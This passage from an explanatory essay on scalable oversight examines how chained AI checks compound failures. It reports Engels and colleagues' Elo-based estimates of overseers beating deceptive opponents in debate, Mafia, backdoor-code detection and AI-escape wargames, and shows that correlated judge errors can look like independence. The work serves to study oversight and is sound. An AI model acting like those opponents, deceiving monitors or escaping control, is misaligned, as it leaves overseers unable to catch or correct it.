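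Such an analysis can help identify which methods to combine, but it cannot show how often they would fail together. Debate, for instance, exposes faked good behaviour only if one debater is willing to report it. Combining methods with different weaknesses can also be less effective than hoped. In stress tests, Canavan and colleagues found that combinations only partly reduced the failures.

### When checks form a chain

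Leike's tests run in parallel, so a lie has to get past all of them. In many combined schemes, each method instead depends on the one before. For example, debates produce labels, the labels are used to train a reward model, and the reward model is used to train the system that people will use. If three such stages each worked 80% of the time, independently, and the scheme needed all three, it would succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³). The weak-to-strong stage can correct some errors in its labels, so the true rate might be higher, but adding such a stage does not by itself make the scheme safer.

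Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied another kind of chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for each role:

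P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by a public chatbot leaderboard. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
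|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

A judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time, so debate's figure is much less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

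A longer chain of overseers has smaller gaps between steps, but every step must succeed. Whether a longer chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both have equal general ability. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a hypothetical opponent 800 points above the first overseer. It assumes that game ratings rise point for point with general ability.

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Opponent has a 100-point advantage at equal ability |
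|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 23.0% | Under 0.001% |

In the first case, four steps are much better than one, but ten are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. In the second case, the overseer is likely to lose even against an equally capable opponent, so every added step makes failure more likely. Developers would need to know which case applies before adding steps.

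The estimates are rough. The opponents acted deceptively because the researchers told them to, and the games are simpler than real oversight. The formula treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between them could make errors compound or diminish. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be out of date.

### What another layer asks of people

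Added checks are most useful to a human overseer when they disagree. If a critic objects to a program that the strong model approved, the engineer can test the objection herself, as she could with the 65-character account name, and may come to understand the fault. With only a trust score for the whole verdict, she would not know where to look. This benefit requires only that one check catches something the others missed, not that the checks are independent in general.

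When all the checks agree, the engineer has no disagreement to examine and must decide how much to trust the result. She would need to know how each check works, when it fails and whether others fail in the same cases. Leike's seven tests form 21 pairs, any of which might share a weakness. One check may also depend on another. For example, a judge who simply defers to a critic adds no new evidence by agreeing.

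The bank could test for shared weaknesses by planting a fault in each of 100 programs. In the earlier example, three independent checks would all miss about one of the faults, while checks with the shared cause would all miss about ten. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. As already noted, though, people can only plant faults they have thought of.

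How often the checks agree in normal use is not a safe guide to whether they are independent. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the researchers altered the reference answers so that some of the judges shared a weakness. As they altered more answers, the majority's verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Someone looking only at the votes would have concluded that the judges had become more independent.

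Every layer therefore gives people another system to investigate. If nobody at the bank can explain why a critic, probe or reward model is reliable, using it to check the strong model means trusting another system they don't understand. The bank might gain more from a less accurate check that the engineer can carry out and understand herself, if it catches some of the faults that all the models miss.
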